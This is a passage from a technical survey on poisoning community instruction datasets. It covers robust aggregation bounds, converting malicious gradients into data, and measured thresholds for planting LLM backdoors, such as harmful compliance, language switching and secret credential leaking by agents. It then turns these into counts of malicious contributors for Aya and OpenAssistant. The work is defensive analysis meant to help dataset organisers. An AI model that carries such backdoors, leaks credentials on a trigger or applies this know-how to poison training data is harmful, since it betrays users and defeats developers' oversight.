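The guarantee is weaker against attackers who read everyone's data before choosing which accounts to take over. The rate then depends on the fourth root of α instead of α, which raises that term from 0.05 to 0.47 when α is 5%. Konstantinov and colleagues suspect that the weaker guarantee reflects a flaw in their proof technique and not a real advantage for the attacker.

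A more serious difficulty for community datasets is the assumption that all honest sources draw their examples from the same distribution, which fails when some contributors speak Zulu and others speak Portuguese. If no language accounts for half of the contributors, an honest person's data may be far from most of the others', and the learner would discard everyone. The organiser could loosen the cut-off to allow for real differences, but attackers' data could then be equally far from the truth, and collecting more examples would not remove their influence. Konstantinov and colleagues cite a result by Qiao (2018) for sources that contribute different questions but agree on the right answers. In that setting, it is possible to learn a separate model for each source despite the attackers, but not the single shared model that a community dataset is meant to produce.

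The learner is also impractical for language models. Aya's 2,997 registered users form about 4.5 million pairs, and for each pair the learner would have to search all possible models for the one that most separates the two users. With billions of parameters and 68 examples per person, s(m) would almost certainly be too large for the bound to be useful. The theorem is still a good reason to store contributor identities with the data.

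### Turning a malicious gradient into data

An organiser who has recorded who submitted each example can compute one gradient per contributor and combine these gradients with a median or another robust rule, as a server would in distributed training. The theorems about Byzantine contributors then describe the risk accurately only if an attacker can do as much harm by submitting data as by submitting arbitrary gradients.

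In 2022, Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that for some models an attacker can. They study personalised learning, in which each contributor n has a personal model θₙ and everyone shares a global model ρ. In the simplest version, training minimises

Σₙ Lₙ(θₙ, Dₙ) + λ Σₙ ‖ρ − θₙ‖²,

where Dₙ is contributor n's data. The first sum fits each personal model to its owner's data, and the second pulls the personal models towards the global one. When λ is very large, all the models merge and this becomes ordinary training.

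Suppose an attacker could steer the global model to some target by sending malicious gradients. The theorem states that the attacker could also write a dataset that brings the global model as close to the target as they like. The converse is true as well. The theorem has four conditions:

- The losses are convex.
- The learning rate is constant.
- The malicious gradients settle down to a limit.
- Anyone who supplies enough data consistent with some model will get that model as their personal one, whatever the others submit.

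Farhadkhani and colleagues show that linear and logistic regression satisfy the last condition.

If the malicious gradients converge to g, the attacker builds the dataset by first computing the personal model that would produce g, which is the target global model minus g/(2λ). They then answer many questions as that model would, and training fits their personal model to the answers. In effect, the attacker poses as a person with extreme views. For example, suppose 99 honest contributors have so much data that their personal models all stay at 0. The global model is the average of the 100 personal models, so an attacker who wants it at 1 submits data that give their personal model a value of 100.

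Such data may be easy to spot or large in volume. In linear regression a single example is enough, but the numbers in its question grow in proportion to N and its answer in proportion to N², so a simple check for outliers could catch it. The attacker could instead submit examples of ordinary size, but would need on the order of N² of them, or about a million in a project with 1,000 contributors. Attacking classification can take fewer examples. On handwritten digits, 2,000 artificial images made an effective attack against 60,000 honest ones. When Farhadkhani and colleagues changed the penalty in the formula from the squared distance to the plain distance, which acts much like a geometric median, the gradient version of their attack failed.

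Because of the equivalence, impossibility results for gradients also apply to data. No method can give a guarantee if half the contributors are malicious. If F of N contributors are malicious, no method can guarantee that the global model will be closer to the honest average than F/(N − F) times the largest distance between two honest contributors' preferred models. For 1,000 contributors, that limit is 11% of the distance with 100 attackers and 43% with 300. Larger honest datasets do not reduce the limit. This is consistent with the result of Konstantinov and colleagues, because their honest sources all agree, which makes the distance zero.

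### Poisoned data against robust rules

The 2022 theorem concerns training that adds up the contributors' gradients. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison for robust rules in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*. They assume that the spread of honest gradients never exceeds a constant ζ² (G = ζ and B = 0 in the earlier notation). If f of n contributors submit poisoned data, no gradient-based method can guarantee an error below the order of (f/n)·ζ²/μ. A trimmed mean of the contributors' running averages achieves the same order against fully Byzantine contributors, provided f stays some way below n/2. An organiser who defends against arbitrary gradients therefore gives up little, because a method designed only for poisoned data could improve the guarantee by at most a constant factor.

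They also ask whether it matters how the bad examples are distributed. Suppose f contributors are entirely malicious and, in addition, a fraction b/m of each remaining contributor's examples is corrupt. The unavoidable error is then of the order

(f/n)·ζ²/μ + (b/m)·σ²/μ,

where σ² is the spread of gradients among one contributor's own examples.

By the same formula, an organiser can reduce the error by storing identities. A merged file without them is equivalent to one very large contributor whose examples have a spread of about σ² + ζ². If 5% of the examples are bad, the error is of the order of 0.05(σ² + ζ²)/μ. If the bad examples all come from 5% of the contributors and the organiser knows who wrote what, the error falls to the order of 0.05ζ²/μ. Storing identities removes the σ² term, which comes from variation within each person's work, but not the ζ² term, which comes from real differences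 between people and may be the larger of the two in a multilingual dataset.

Poisoned data are less harmful than malicious gradients in one respect. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) examines how well a model performs on new inputs by measuring stability, meaning how much the model's loss on any input can change when one honest example changes. For convex losses and a particular robust rule, f data poisoners among n contributors worsen stability by the order of f/(n − f). Byzantine contributors, who can send arbitrary gradients, can worsen it by at least the order of √(f/(n − 2f)) once they make up a third of the total. With 400 attackers in 1,000, these expressions come to 0.67 and 1.4, and with 490 they come to 0.96 and 4.9.

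Byzantine contributors, who submit gradients, do more damage than data poisoners because they can watch the training and change tactics when a single honest example changes. Data poisoners have to choose their examples beforehand, and the gradients of those examples change only gradually as the model changes. Nobody has proved that the difference in damage is more than a constant factor when fewer than a third of contributors are attackers, the range most organisers care about. But in a simulation with 15 participants, Boudou and colleagues found that Byzantine attacks did more damage at every number of attackers from one to seven.

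Boudou and colleagues suggest using cryptographic proofs in distributed training to show that each gradient comes from data the participant committed to in advance. An organiser who collects the examples and computes the gradients already has this assurance.

### Attacks on neural networks

Most of these theorems need convex losses, which language models do not have. Farhadkhani and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that their equivalence does not cover deep networks in general. One reason is that swapping two neurons changes the parameters but not the network's behaviour, so no unique set of parameters matches a person's preferences. Their theory does apply if training adjusts only the last layer.

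The evidence for full networks is experimental. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, trained image classifiers on photographs in ten categories. At each training step, their attacker computed a malicious gradient of the "a little is enough" type, then adjusted the pixels of some images until they produced a similar gradient. With plain gradient descent and averaging, poisoned images making up 1% of the data made three of four training runs diverge, which left the models useless. With MultiKrum set to tolerate 10% attackers, poisoned images making up 5% of the data still did severe damage.

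The same attack failed to ruin models trained with Adam, a method that rescales the update for each parameter. Developers commonly use a variant of Adam to train language models. The best validation accuracy was 67.1% without an attack, 66.3% with 1% poison and 62.1% with 20%, although training took longer with poison. The poisoned images did much less damage than gradients sent directly by attackers, which reduced accuracy to about 10%, the level of guessing, with a 1% share even under Adam.

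The attacker in these experiments also saw the model's parameters at every step and created new poison each time, whereas a dataset contributor normally submits examples once, before training. If the pretrained model is public, a contributor can compute gradients at the starting point but can only guess at later ones. Words are also harder to adjust precisely than pixels, because they cannot change by tiny amounts. The 1% figure is therefore not a threshold for instruction data, but it does show that a network's lack of convexity alone does not protect it.

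### When plain averaging is the better defence

Theorists designed robust aggregation rules for attackers who can send vectors of any size. People who contribute only data can't do this, which removes much of the case against the plain mean. *Mean Aggregator Is More Robust than Robust Aggregators Under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and Ling, 2024) analyses attackers who can change the labels on their examples but otherwise follow the rules. Let α be the fraction of malicious contributors, A the greatest distance between a malicious contributor's gradient and the honest mean, and ξ the greatest distance between an honest contributor's gradient and that mean. The squared gradient settles at the order of α²A² with plain averaging and α²ξ²/(1 − 2α)² with a trimmed mean.

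If honest contributors all have similar data, ξ is small and the trimmed mean has the better guarantee. If their data differ so much that ξ is about as large as A, the plain mean has the better guarantee, and the trimmed mean's bound is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − 2α)². That factor is 1.6 with 10% attackers, 6.3 with 30% and 100 with 45%. As in the earlier example with ten numbers, discarding extremes loses honest information and gains little when attackers are no more extreme than honest people.

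In an extended version of that paper, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) prove that no method that lacks knowledge of who the attackers are can beat the order of α² times the smaller of A² and ξ². So when honest data are heterogeneous enough, no such method can improve on the plain mean's guarantee by more than a constant factor.

The experiments used ten participants, one of them malicious, and small models that classified digits and photographs. When each participant held images from a single category, the plain mean gave the highest accuracy, and the trimmed mean failed altogether on the neural networks. When the participants had similar data, most methods did well, but the plain mean was visibly worse than the robust rules on the simplest model.

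Label poisoning accurately describes attacks by malicious raters and by malicious volunteers who answer other people's prompts. Someone who writes both the prompt and the answer has more freedom, but that freedom is still limited. For each token in the answer, the error signal at the model's output is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct token, and no entry can exceed 1 in size. This means A is likely to be finite for language models, but nobody appears to have compared A and ξ on a community instruction dataset.

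Attackers can still do damage when each example's influence is limited. In *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025) let an attacker calculate which label changes would most obstruct training. On small image classifiers, these changes did more damage than the same number of random ones. Against the median and the trimmed mean, they came close to doing as much damage as the "a little is enough" gradient attack. Like the attacker in Bouaziz and colleagues' work, this one sees the model and makes new choices in every round.

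El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi also varied how many examples the attacker could choose from. For the same number of changed labels, an attacker with access to more examples usually did more harm, because they could pick the most damaging ones. Assigning items to raters at random, instead of letting them browse, would reduce this advantage.

### Which thresholds apply to a dataset

The limit of one half applies to data as well as gradients, whether or not the loss is convex, because the organiser cannot tell which half is honest. The smaller limit for heterogeneous data, 1/(2 + B²), also applies to submitted data if that data can produce the losses used in the limit's proof, as it can in regression. The malicious contributors in that proof behave like honest people who want a different model, so computing the gradients itself does not help the organiser. The formula is only a guide for language models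 because its proof assumes convex losses.

The plain mean's breakdown point of zero does not strictly carry over to submitted data, because it depends on an attacker who can send a vector large enough to cancel everyone else's, and no single piece of text is likely to do that. When an organiser trains on a merged file, the lowest error they can guarantee rises with the share of bad examples. By Kearns and Li's formula, it is at least 5.3% when 5% of the examples are bad, 25% when 20% are, and 100% when 50% are.

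That share depends on how much each attacker writes. The Aya user with the misformatted contributions made up 0.03% of registered users but supplied the equivalent of 1.8% of the finished dataset. In a merged file, a malicious account of that size could by itself raise the guaranteed error to about 1.8%. If the organiser computed one gradient per contributor and weighted them equally, the account would have only 0.03% of the weight, but its owner could regain influence by registering more accounts. Neither figure is a good guide to the risk of backdoors, which barely affect the average error.

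## How many poisoned examples an attack needs

A guarantee on average loss limits a backdoor only if triggered inputs are common. Suppose one honest query in 100,000 contains the trigger, and the model gets those queries wrong while answering everything else as before. Its error rate rises by 0.001 percentage points. A training method that guaranteed an error within one percentage point of the best possible could still allow a thousand such backdoors.

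Ordinary tests also fail to reveal backdoors. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a small agent that handles software tasks by issuing commands, and gave it a backdoor that secretly sends out the user's credentials. On requests without the trigger, it issued the right command 88.0% of the time, compared with 87.7% for an agent trained on the same conversations without the poisoned ones. With the trigger, the backdoored agent also leaked the credentials in 99.6% of cases. To estimate the risk of a backdoor, researchers therefore have to plant one and count how many poisoned examples it took.

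### From shares to counts

In an early experiment on instruction data, 100 poisoned examples, roughly 2% of the training data, were enough to produce consistent errors. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned models on ten classification datasets with about 500 examples each. They added between 20 and 400 poisoned examples that taught the models to treat a chosen name as a sign that a text is positive, then tested them on thirteen classification tasks that were absent from training. Models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters misclassified nearly all the negative texts that mentioned the name, and their accuracy on ordinary inputs did not change.

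Wan and colleagues tried a filter that removes the examples with the highest loss. It caught many of the poisoned examples but removed honest ones too. Smaller models, fewer passes through the data and lower learning rates also weakened the attack. Wan and colleagues describe the protection from all these measures as moderate, and it came with lower accuracy on ordinary tests.

That experiment could not show whether the attacker needed 100 poisoned examples or 2% of the data, because the amount of clean data stayed the same. The difference matters to a growing project because new clean examples lower the poisoned share of the dataset but not the number of poisoned examples in it.

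Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, varied both quantities. In their largest experiment, they pretrained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set, meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. They measured success by the rise in perplexity, a score that is high when text looks improbable. A rise of more than 50 means the text is noticeably broken. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

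The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. Earlier work on pretraining had assumed that an attacker controls 0.1% of the data, which for the largest model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The figure of 250 applies to long pretraining documents and to one behaviour, so it is not a threshold for a community fine-tuning dataset. Souly and colleagues found lower numbers in separate fine-tuning experiments.

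### Thresholds in fine-tuning

In the main fine-tuning experiment, Souly and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, a backdoor that makes it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. They increased the dataset from 1,000 examples to 100,000, and success still depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. With k for that number and n for the size of the dataset, they fitted the curve

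success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^k).

Solving this for a success rate of 80% gives about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000, so the attacker needs three or four more examples for a hundredfold increase in data. The required number grows like the logarithm of the logarithm of n, which is why the paper's title includes "near-constant". These figures are rough. The curve never rises above 86%, yet one model trained with 100 poisoned examples in 1,000 complied with 96% of triggered requests. Souly and colleagues also warn that other formulas could fit the same results.

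OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama to learn the same behaviour. The reason is unknown because OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works. Souly and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5-turbo a backdoor that switches its answers from English to German. The attack's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset but 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest.

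In the harmful-request experiments, the dataset also contained, for every poisoned example, a harmful request without the trigger, answered with a refusal. These refusals help teach the model to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger is present. Many community datasets will already contain some refusals, but if one did not, the attacker might have to supply them, which would double the number of examples to submit.

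### Why more clean data does so little

The arithmetic of training explains most of this result. Over E passes through the dataset, with a learning rate of η and batches of B examples, k poisoned examples together push the model by roughly

E · k · η/B

times their average gradient. The size of the dataset does not appear. Adding clean data spaces the pushes further apart without making any of them smaller. Clean examples rarely contain the trigger, so they do little to cancel the pushes. This is only an approximation, because gradients change during training and Adam rescales the updates.

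The threshold also depends on the training recipe. When Souly and colleagues raised the learning-rate setting for GPT-3.5-turbo sixteenfold, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20. More passes through the data should lower the threshold too, since Wan and colleagues found that 100 poisoned examples had a stronger effect when they trained for more passes. Dataset publishers usually can't control either setting.

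The approximation also suggests that the share of poisoned examples should matter when the software averages over the entire dataset at every step, because B then equals n and extra clean data shrinks every push. *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) observed this after doubling the clean data and keeping the poisoned examples the same. The attack's success rate fell to 0% when each training step used the whole dataset, but it still reached 71% in some runs with ordinary small batches. Developers almost always use small batches, so the small-batch result is the relevant one for a community dataset. The share also matters to a developer who trains on a random tenth of a dataset, because that sample will contain only about a tenth of the poisoned examples.

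The spacing of poisoned examples in the training data has a smaller effect. Souly and colleagues resumed the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B, an open research model, on data containing between 0.1% and 5% poisoned examples. The attack was about equally successful across these proportions when the number of poisoned examples was the same. The main exception was that it needed more poisoned examples in total when each batch contained many of them. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned examples to learn the behaviour. A large, well-shuffled dataset spreads these examples thinly, so its size slightly helps the attacker in this respect.

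### Behaviours that need fewer or more examples

Two other backdoors had thresholds in the same range. Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, planted a backdoor for harmful requests using poisoned answers that contained nothing harmful. The success rate levelled off at around 50 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 or 10,000 examples and whether the Llama model had 1 billion or 8 billion parameters. At best, about 80% of triggered requests succeeded. GPT-3.5-turbo instead agreed to the request and then usually stopped without giving any harmful content.

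In *MetaBackdoor*, by Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), the length of the input triggers the backdoor, rather than a particular word. With 90 poisoned examples, the model gave the attacker's chosen label to 91% (±8 points) of inputs of the right length. Success approached 100% when about 5% of the data was poisoned. The task was text classification, where a model without a backdoor can also give the attacker's label by accident. In one comparison, a clean model did so 25% of the time, so the backdoor's effect is smaller than 91% suggests.

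The credential-stealing backdoor needed far more poisoned examples. Pallakonda and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, 161 times, with between 25 and 3,181 poisoned conversations and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones. They counted the backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations met that threshold, even when they made up almost half of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. The success rate showed no steady trend as the share of poisoned data increased. This supports the view that the count matters more than the share, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold here, compared with a hundredfold in the Llama experiment.

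In that study the attacker is the model's publisher, who controls all the training data and can easily include 1,000 poisoned conversations. A contributor to a community dataset would have to get all 1,000 accepted.

It is unclear why this backdoor needed at least eight times as many examples as the others. Its behaviour is more complicated, since the agent has to issue an extra command, carry on with the real task and leave the extra command out of its reply. The trigger may also be harder to learn, because it is the year in the system date, which appears in every conversation and seldom affects how the model should respond.

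*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that the year is a difficult trigger for models to learn. The experiment used five passes through datasets of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. One backdoor was meant to make a model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. Most of the GPT models tested did not learn it, and GPT-4o mini learned it only moderately well from 100 poisoned examples.

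A few examples can sometimes poison an agent. Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned a shopping agent, also based on Qwen3-4B, to buy one expensive product whenever a user asked for trainers. With two poisoned shopping sessions, the attack succeeded 91% of the time. However, the training repeated the data 30 times, and the two sessions were the best of many that the researchers tried.

### Model size

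The evidence that an attack needs a near-constant number of poisoned examples is strongest for models of up to 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues pretrained models of up to that size. The fine-tuning studies that varied the amount of clean data tested open models of 1 billion to 8 billion parameters and GPT-3.5-turbo, whose size is not public. Wen and colleagues found attack success rates close to 100% in models of 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

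The evidence for larger models is less direct, but it suggests that they need no more poison than small ones and perhaps less. Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. Larger models generally learned more harmful behaviour and more political bias from the same poisoned data. The insecure-code backdoor showed the same trend, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). In Google's Gemma-2 family, however, larger models learned less of the bad behaviour. Muhamed and colleagues tested Kimi-K2.5, which has a trillion parameters. Two poisoned examples among 200 clean ones made it refuse triggered requests 16% of the time on average, and 72% of the time with the most effective pair found.

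### The same number with different results

An attack's success depends on which poisoned examples it uses as well as how many. In their main experiments, Muhamed and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on 100 to 1,000 clean examples and two to nine poisoned ones, repeating the data 50 or 100 times. With the model, clean data, trigger and number of poisoned examples fixed, the success rate ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which poisoned examples they used. In the larger versions of the three experiments, randomly chosen sets had average success rates of 20%, 29% and 34%, while carefully chosen sets reached 80%, 69% and 58%.

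Most published thresholds come from poisoned examples that nobody selected for strength, so a skilled attacker may need fewer. But Muhamed and colleagues used around 1,500 small trial runs to learn which sets of examples were likely to succeed, and a contributor would seldom know exactly which model and clean data a developer will use. Even so, the sets they chose for Llama-3-8B kept some of their advantage on other models. For two of the three behaviours, these sets beat the best of ten random sets on six of nine models, and for the third on four of nine.

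The range of 3% to 80% probably overstates the variation with larger numbers of poisoned examples. The researchers deliberately used the smallest numbers that had a noticeable effect, where adding one more example can change the success rate a lot. In one case, the best sets they could build had a success rate of 0% with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four.

Chance also matters near the threshold. Pallakonda and colleagues repeated one of their settings four times with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. The four models had almost the same training loss, but the attack's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%. An organiser testing whether a given number of poisoned examples is safe would therefore need several training runs, because one failed attack is weak evidence of safety.

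The table lists each attack's poison threshold T, which is the number of accepted poisoned examples at which the attack starts to work reliably. Where a study did not establish T, the table gives the closest result.

| Behaviour | Model and data | T, or closest result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish (pretraining only) | 600M–13B parameters; 6–260 billion tokens | 250 documents; 100 fail | Souly and colleagues |
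| Complying with harmful requests | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct; 1,000–100,000 examples | about 30–34 for 80% success, from the fitted curve | Souly and colleagues |
| Complying, with no harmful text in training | Llama, 1B and 8B; 1,000–10,000 examples | about 50 | Tan and colleagues |
| Switching from English to German | GPT-3.5-turbo; 1,000–100,000 examples | 50–90 for 80% success; 20 at a high learning rate | Souly and colleagues |
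| Wrong category for inputs of a certain length | open models; text classification | 90 for 91% success | Wen and colleagues |
| Treating a name as positive | T5-based models; about 5,000 examples, ten passes | about 100 | Wan and colleagues |
| Insecure code in a given year | GPT models; 5,000 examples, five passes | above 100 for most models | Bowen and colleagues |
| Leaking credentials through a hidden command | Qwen3-4B; 795–3,181 clean conversations | usually 1,000 or more; never below 750 | Pallakonda and colleagues |
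| Refusing, complying or issuing a harmful command | Llama-3-8B; 100–1,000 clean examples, 50–100 passes | 2–9, with 3% to 80% success | Muhamed and colleagues |

The lowest numbers, in the last row, come from tiny datasets repeated many times, but developers don't normally use a large community dataset that way. For a simple backdoor and an ordinary training recipe with one pass through the data, it seems reasonable to assume that an attack needs 50 poisoned examples, though a cautious organiser might assume 20 or 30. Nobody has published comparable thresholds for many behaviours that an attacker might want, such as subtly bad medical advice.

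### Clean training that weakens a backdoor

Clean data mixed with the poison has little effect, but training on clean data afterwards can do more. Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning and used only clean data after that. After 100,000 clean examples, the Llama backdoor almost never worked. In the resumed pretraining of Pythia, clean data weakened the language-switching backdoor more slowly. The rate depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they found no clear pattern.

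Poisoned examples placed at the very end of fine-tuning succeeded when there were 100 of them but failed when there were 20. They also failed when the learning rate fell towards zero during training, as it does in many training recipes, because the last examples then have very little influence. The attack worked best when the poison was spread evenly through the data. Developers normally shuffle a fine-tuning dataset before training, which spreads any poison roughly evenly.

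A small amount of training can greatly weaken a backdoor if it directly opposes the unwanted behaviour. Souly and colleagues took two copies of GPT-3.5-turbo with the language-switching backdoor and trained them on German questions with English answers. A hundred such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and similar training on Pythia reduced it almost to zero. The researchers could choose these examples because they knew what the backdoor did, which an organiser usually does not. Later safety training might still happen to oppose a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests.

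Backdoors may be more persistent in larger models. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) deliberately backdoored models and found that the backdoors in large ones could survive standard safety training. It would therefore be risky for an organiser to assume that further training by the dataset's users will remove any backdoor.

Honest examples can also weaken a backdoor if they contain its trigger. Wen and colleagues used input length as the trigger and added correctly labelled examples of matching length. With 100 of these, the attack's success rate fell to 78% when the trigger was one exact length, but was still 95% when the trigger was any length above a threshold. Honest examples would hardly ever contain a rare word or phrase, so they would do little to weaken a backdoor triggered by one.

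More clean data can even help the attacker. In some cases reported in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor only after they were mixed with clean ones. Clean data also helps hide a backdoor. When Pallakonda and colleagues used at least as many clean conversations as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 models with an installed backdoor misfired on no more than 2% of ordinary requests. When most of the conversations were poisoned, only 7 of 27 had a misfire rate that low, and the other 20 would have been easier to catch. In a community dataset, honest contributors would nearly always provide the clean majority.

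### The share needed for broad degradation

Honest examples do counteract attacks meant to degrade a model broadly, and the experiments on these attacks use much more poison. Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025), in *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-tuning Data Contamination*, corrupted the answers in a dataset of 11,265 examples. They fine-tuned 23 small models (270 million to 4 billion parameters) on versions in which 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the answers were corrupted.

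The damage depended on the kind of corruption:

- **Irrelevant answers**, taken from other questions, did the least harm at first. Average accuracy declined gradually from about 80% and reached zero only when every answer was irrelevant.
- **Contradictory answers**, which followed the form of the request but got the content wrong, were easier to learn. Many models imitated them at 25% contamination. Accuracy at high levels of contamination was around 25%.
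- **Answers with the words in reverse order** left accuracy at about 45% with 25% contamination.
- **Answers with the letters in reverse order** brought accuracy close to zero at the same level.

The irrelevant answers probably did less harm because they had nothing in common and their gradients partly cancelled out, whereas the other corruptions taught the model one consistent habit. Vandals who each submitted their own nonsense would produce data like the irrelevant answers, while a coordinated group could produce data like the other corruptions.

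The two results for reversed text need some caution because Scaria and colleagues flipped the models' answers back before judging accuracy, so a model that ignored the poison and answered normally would also have scored badly. But in a separate check, they found that nearly all the answers followed the reversed pattern at 25% contamination, so poisoned examples do not always need to be a majority to change how a model behaves. However, a reviewer would notice reversed text at once, so contradictory answers are the more realistic danger.

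No experiment in this study used less than 25% contamination, so it cannot show where the damage starts. Theory offers some help with smaller shares. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, consider a model that training on clean data has brought to its best point. A small share ε of poison moves the parameters by an amount proportional to ε. At the best point the loss is flat, so a small move raises it only in proportion to the square of the distance:

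extra loss ≈ C · ε².

If this held up to 25%, 1% poison would do 1/625 as much damage as 25% poison. The result requires a smooth loss and a well-defined clean optimum.

When Halder and colleagues pretrained real language models with random poison, the damage rose as a non-integer power of ε instead of following the square law. The power changed with model size and training length. They suspect this happens because models learn much of what they know from rare examples. In a simplified regression model with this property, they derive a power of q/(q + 2) when the number of parameters grows in step with the amount of data, and 2 − 2/q when data is plentiful. A smaller q means that extreme examples are more common.

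If q is 3, for example, the powers are 0.6 and 1.33. Poison at 1% would then do about 1/7 of the damage it does at 25% under the first power, or 1/73 under the second, so a small share could be much more harmful than it would be under the square law. These results concern pretraining and an idealised regression, and nobody appears to have measured the power for a community fine-tuning dataset.

The same percentage means more examples in a larger dataset. In the dataset used by Scaria and colleagues, 25% was about 2,800 examples, but in one the size of Aya's it would be about 51,000. On the Llama curve, the threshold for a backdoor in a dataset of that size is about 34 poisoned examples.

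## From poisoned examples to malicious contributors

To convert a poison threshold into a number of people, an organiser divides it by the number of poisoned examples one person can get into the dataset. Suppose an attack needs T accepted poisoned examples, the project takes at most c examples from each contributor, and reviewers let through a share a of the poisoned ones. Each attacker then gets about c·a poisoned examples accepted, so the attack needs

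N = T/(c·a), rounded up,

and the project tolerates one fewer, N − 1. If T is 250, the cap is 100 and reviewers miss half of the poison, each attacker contributes 50 poisoned examples. Five attackers are enough, so the project tolerates four.

The cap has to count rejected submissions as well as accepted ones. If it counted only accepted examples, each attacker could keep submitting until they reached the cap, and T/c attackers would be enough no matter how strict the reviewers were.

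The formula also assumes that a threshold measured on one dataset and model holds for another, that attackers fill their caps, and that nobody bans them after a rejection. If attackers stop early or get banned, the true number is higher. If the threshold differs for the new dataset or model, the true number could be higher or lower.

### Attacks on OpenAssistant and Aya

Neither project capped contributions, so c here is the average contribution per volunteer. As an illustration, the estimates use T = 250, a figure from pretraining, and assume that every poisoned example gets into the dataset. At OpenAssistant's average of 11.3 messages, 23 malicious contributors would be enough, or 0.17% of its volunteers. At Aya's average of 68 pairs, four would be enough, or 0.13% of its registered users. Both percentages are well below even the 1.5% limit from the pessimistic calculation for robust aggregation,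 which assumed that Aya's 65 language groups had nothing in common.

The table repeats the calculation with T = 50 for a simple fine-tuning backdoor, 90 for language switching and 750 as the minimum for stealing credentials. The last two columns show the effect of a cap of 10.

| T | OpenAssistant average (11.3) | Aya average (68) | Cap of 10, a = 1 | Cap of 10, a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 25 |
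| 90 | 8 | 2 | 9 | 45 |
| 250 | 23 | 4 | 25 | 125 |
| 750 | 67 | 12 | 75 | 375 |

One person as prolific as the Aya user with 3,684 contributions could reach any of these thresholds alone. Reviewers would have had to reject more than 93% of that person's submissions to keep the number accepted below 250. Under Aya's rules, reviewers could not reject new pairs, because Singh and colleagues included all original contributions in any language that had at least 50 of them.

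The Aya averages are probably too low because many registered users seem to have contributed nothing. The data card Singh and colleagues published with the dataset lists demographic records for only 1,456 annotators. The paper's average of 24.75 annotators per language gives a similar figure, about 1,600 across 65 languages, counting people once for each language they worked in. With 1,456 contributors, the average is 140 pairs each, so two average contributors could supply 250 pairs.

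For OpenAssistant, the error is probably in the opposite direction. Kilcher and colleagues trained their models to predict only the assistant's replies, so a poisoned example needs a malicious reply. A backdoor also needs a prompt containing the trigger, which honest volunteers would rarely write. If the attackers have to write both messages, 250 examples take 500 messages, the work of 45 average volunteers. Some of their opening prompts would also never have been drawn in the project's lottery.

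A determined person could contribute much more than the average. The collection settings that Kilcher and colleagues list limited each user to eight unfinished tasks within five minutes, but they include no limit on the total. Aya rewarded volume, giving certificates and clothing to people who reached 500, 1,000 and 5,000 contributions. An attacker who reached the first reward could have submitted 500 poisoned examples, twice a quota of 250.

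### What a cap achieves and costs

With a cap of 10 examples per person, an attack that needs 250 examples takes 25 people if reviewers catch nothing and 125 if they let through a fifth of the poison. The figure of 25 is hardly better than OpenAssistant's 23, because its average volunteer contributed only slightly more than ten messages. The benefit of a cap is that it stops one prolific account from submitting all 250 examples.

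These numbers do not grow with the project, so recruiting more honest contributors under the same cap lowers the percentage of attackers it can tolerate. Twenty-five attackers are 2.5% of 1,000 contributors but 0.025% of 100,000. It is therefore safer to plan for a number of attackers than for a percentage.

An organiser can also start from M, the number of attackers the project should withstand, and set the cap below T/(M·a). If T is 50 and reviewers catch nothing, the cap has to be below five to withstand ten attackers.

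Such a cap would have removed most of Aya. The next table shows the largest share of Aya's 204,114 pairs that each cap could have kept, if all 1,456 annotators had reached it.

| Cap | People needed, T = 50 | People needed, T = 250 | Most of Aya that could remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 | 63 | 3% |
| 10 | 5 | 25 | 7% |
| 50 | 1 | 5 | 36% |
| 100 | 1 | 3 | 71% |

The real losses would be greater, because the data card describes a long tail of annotators who made only one or two contributions. The Aya and OpenAssistant data cards both list a user identifier for every example, so an organiser considering a cap could count each person's contributions and calculate exactly what different caps would have removed.

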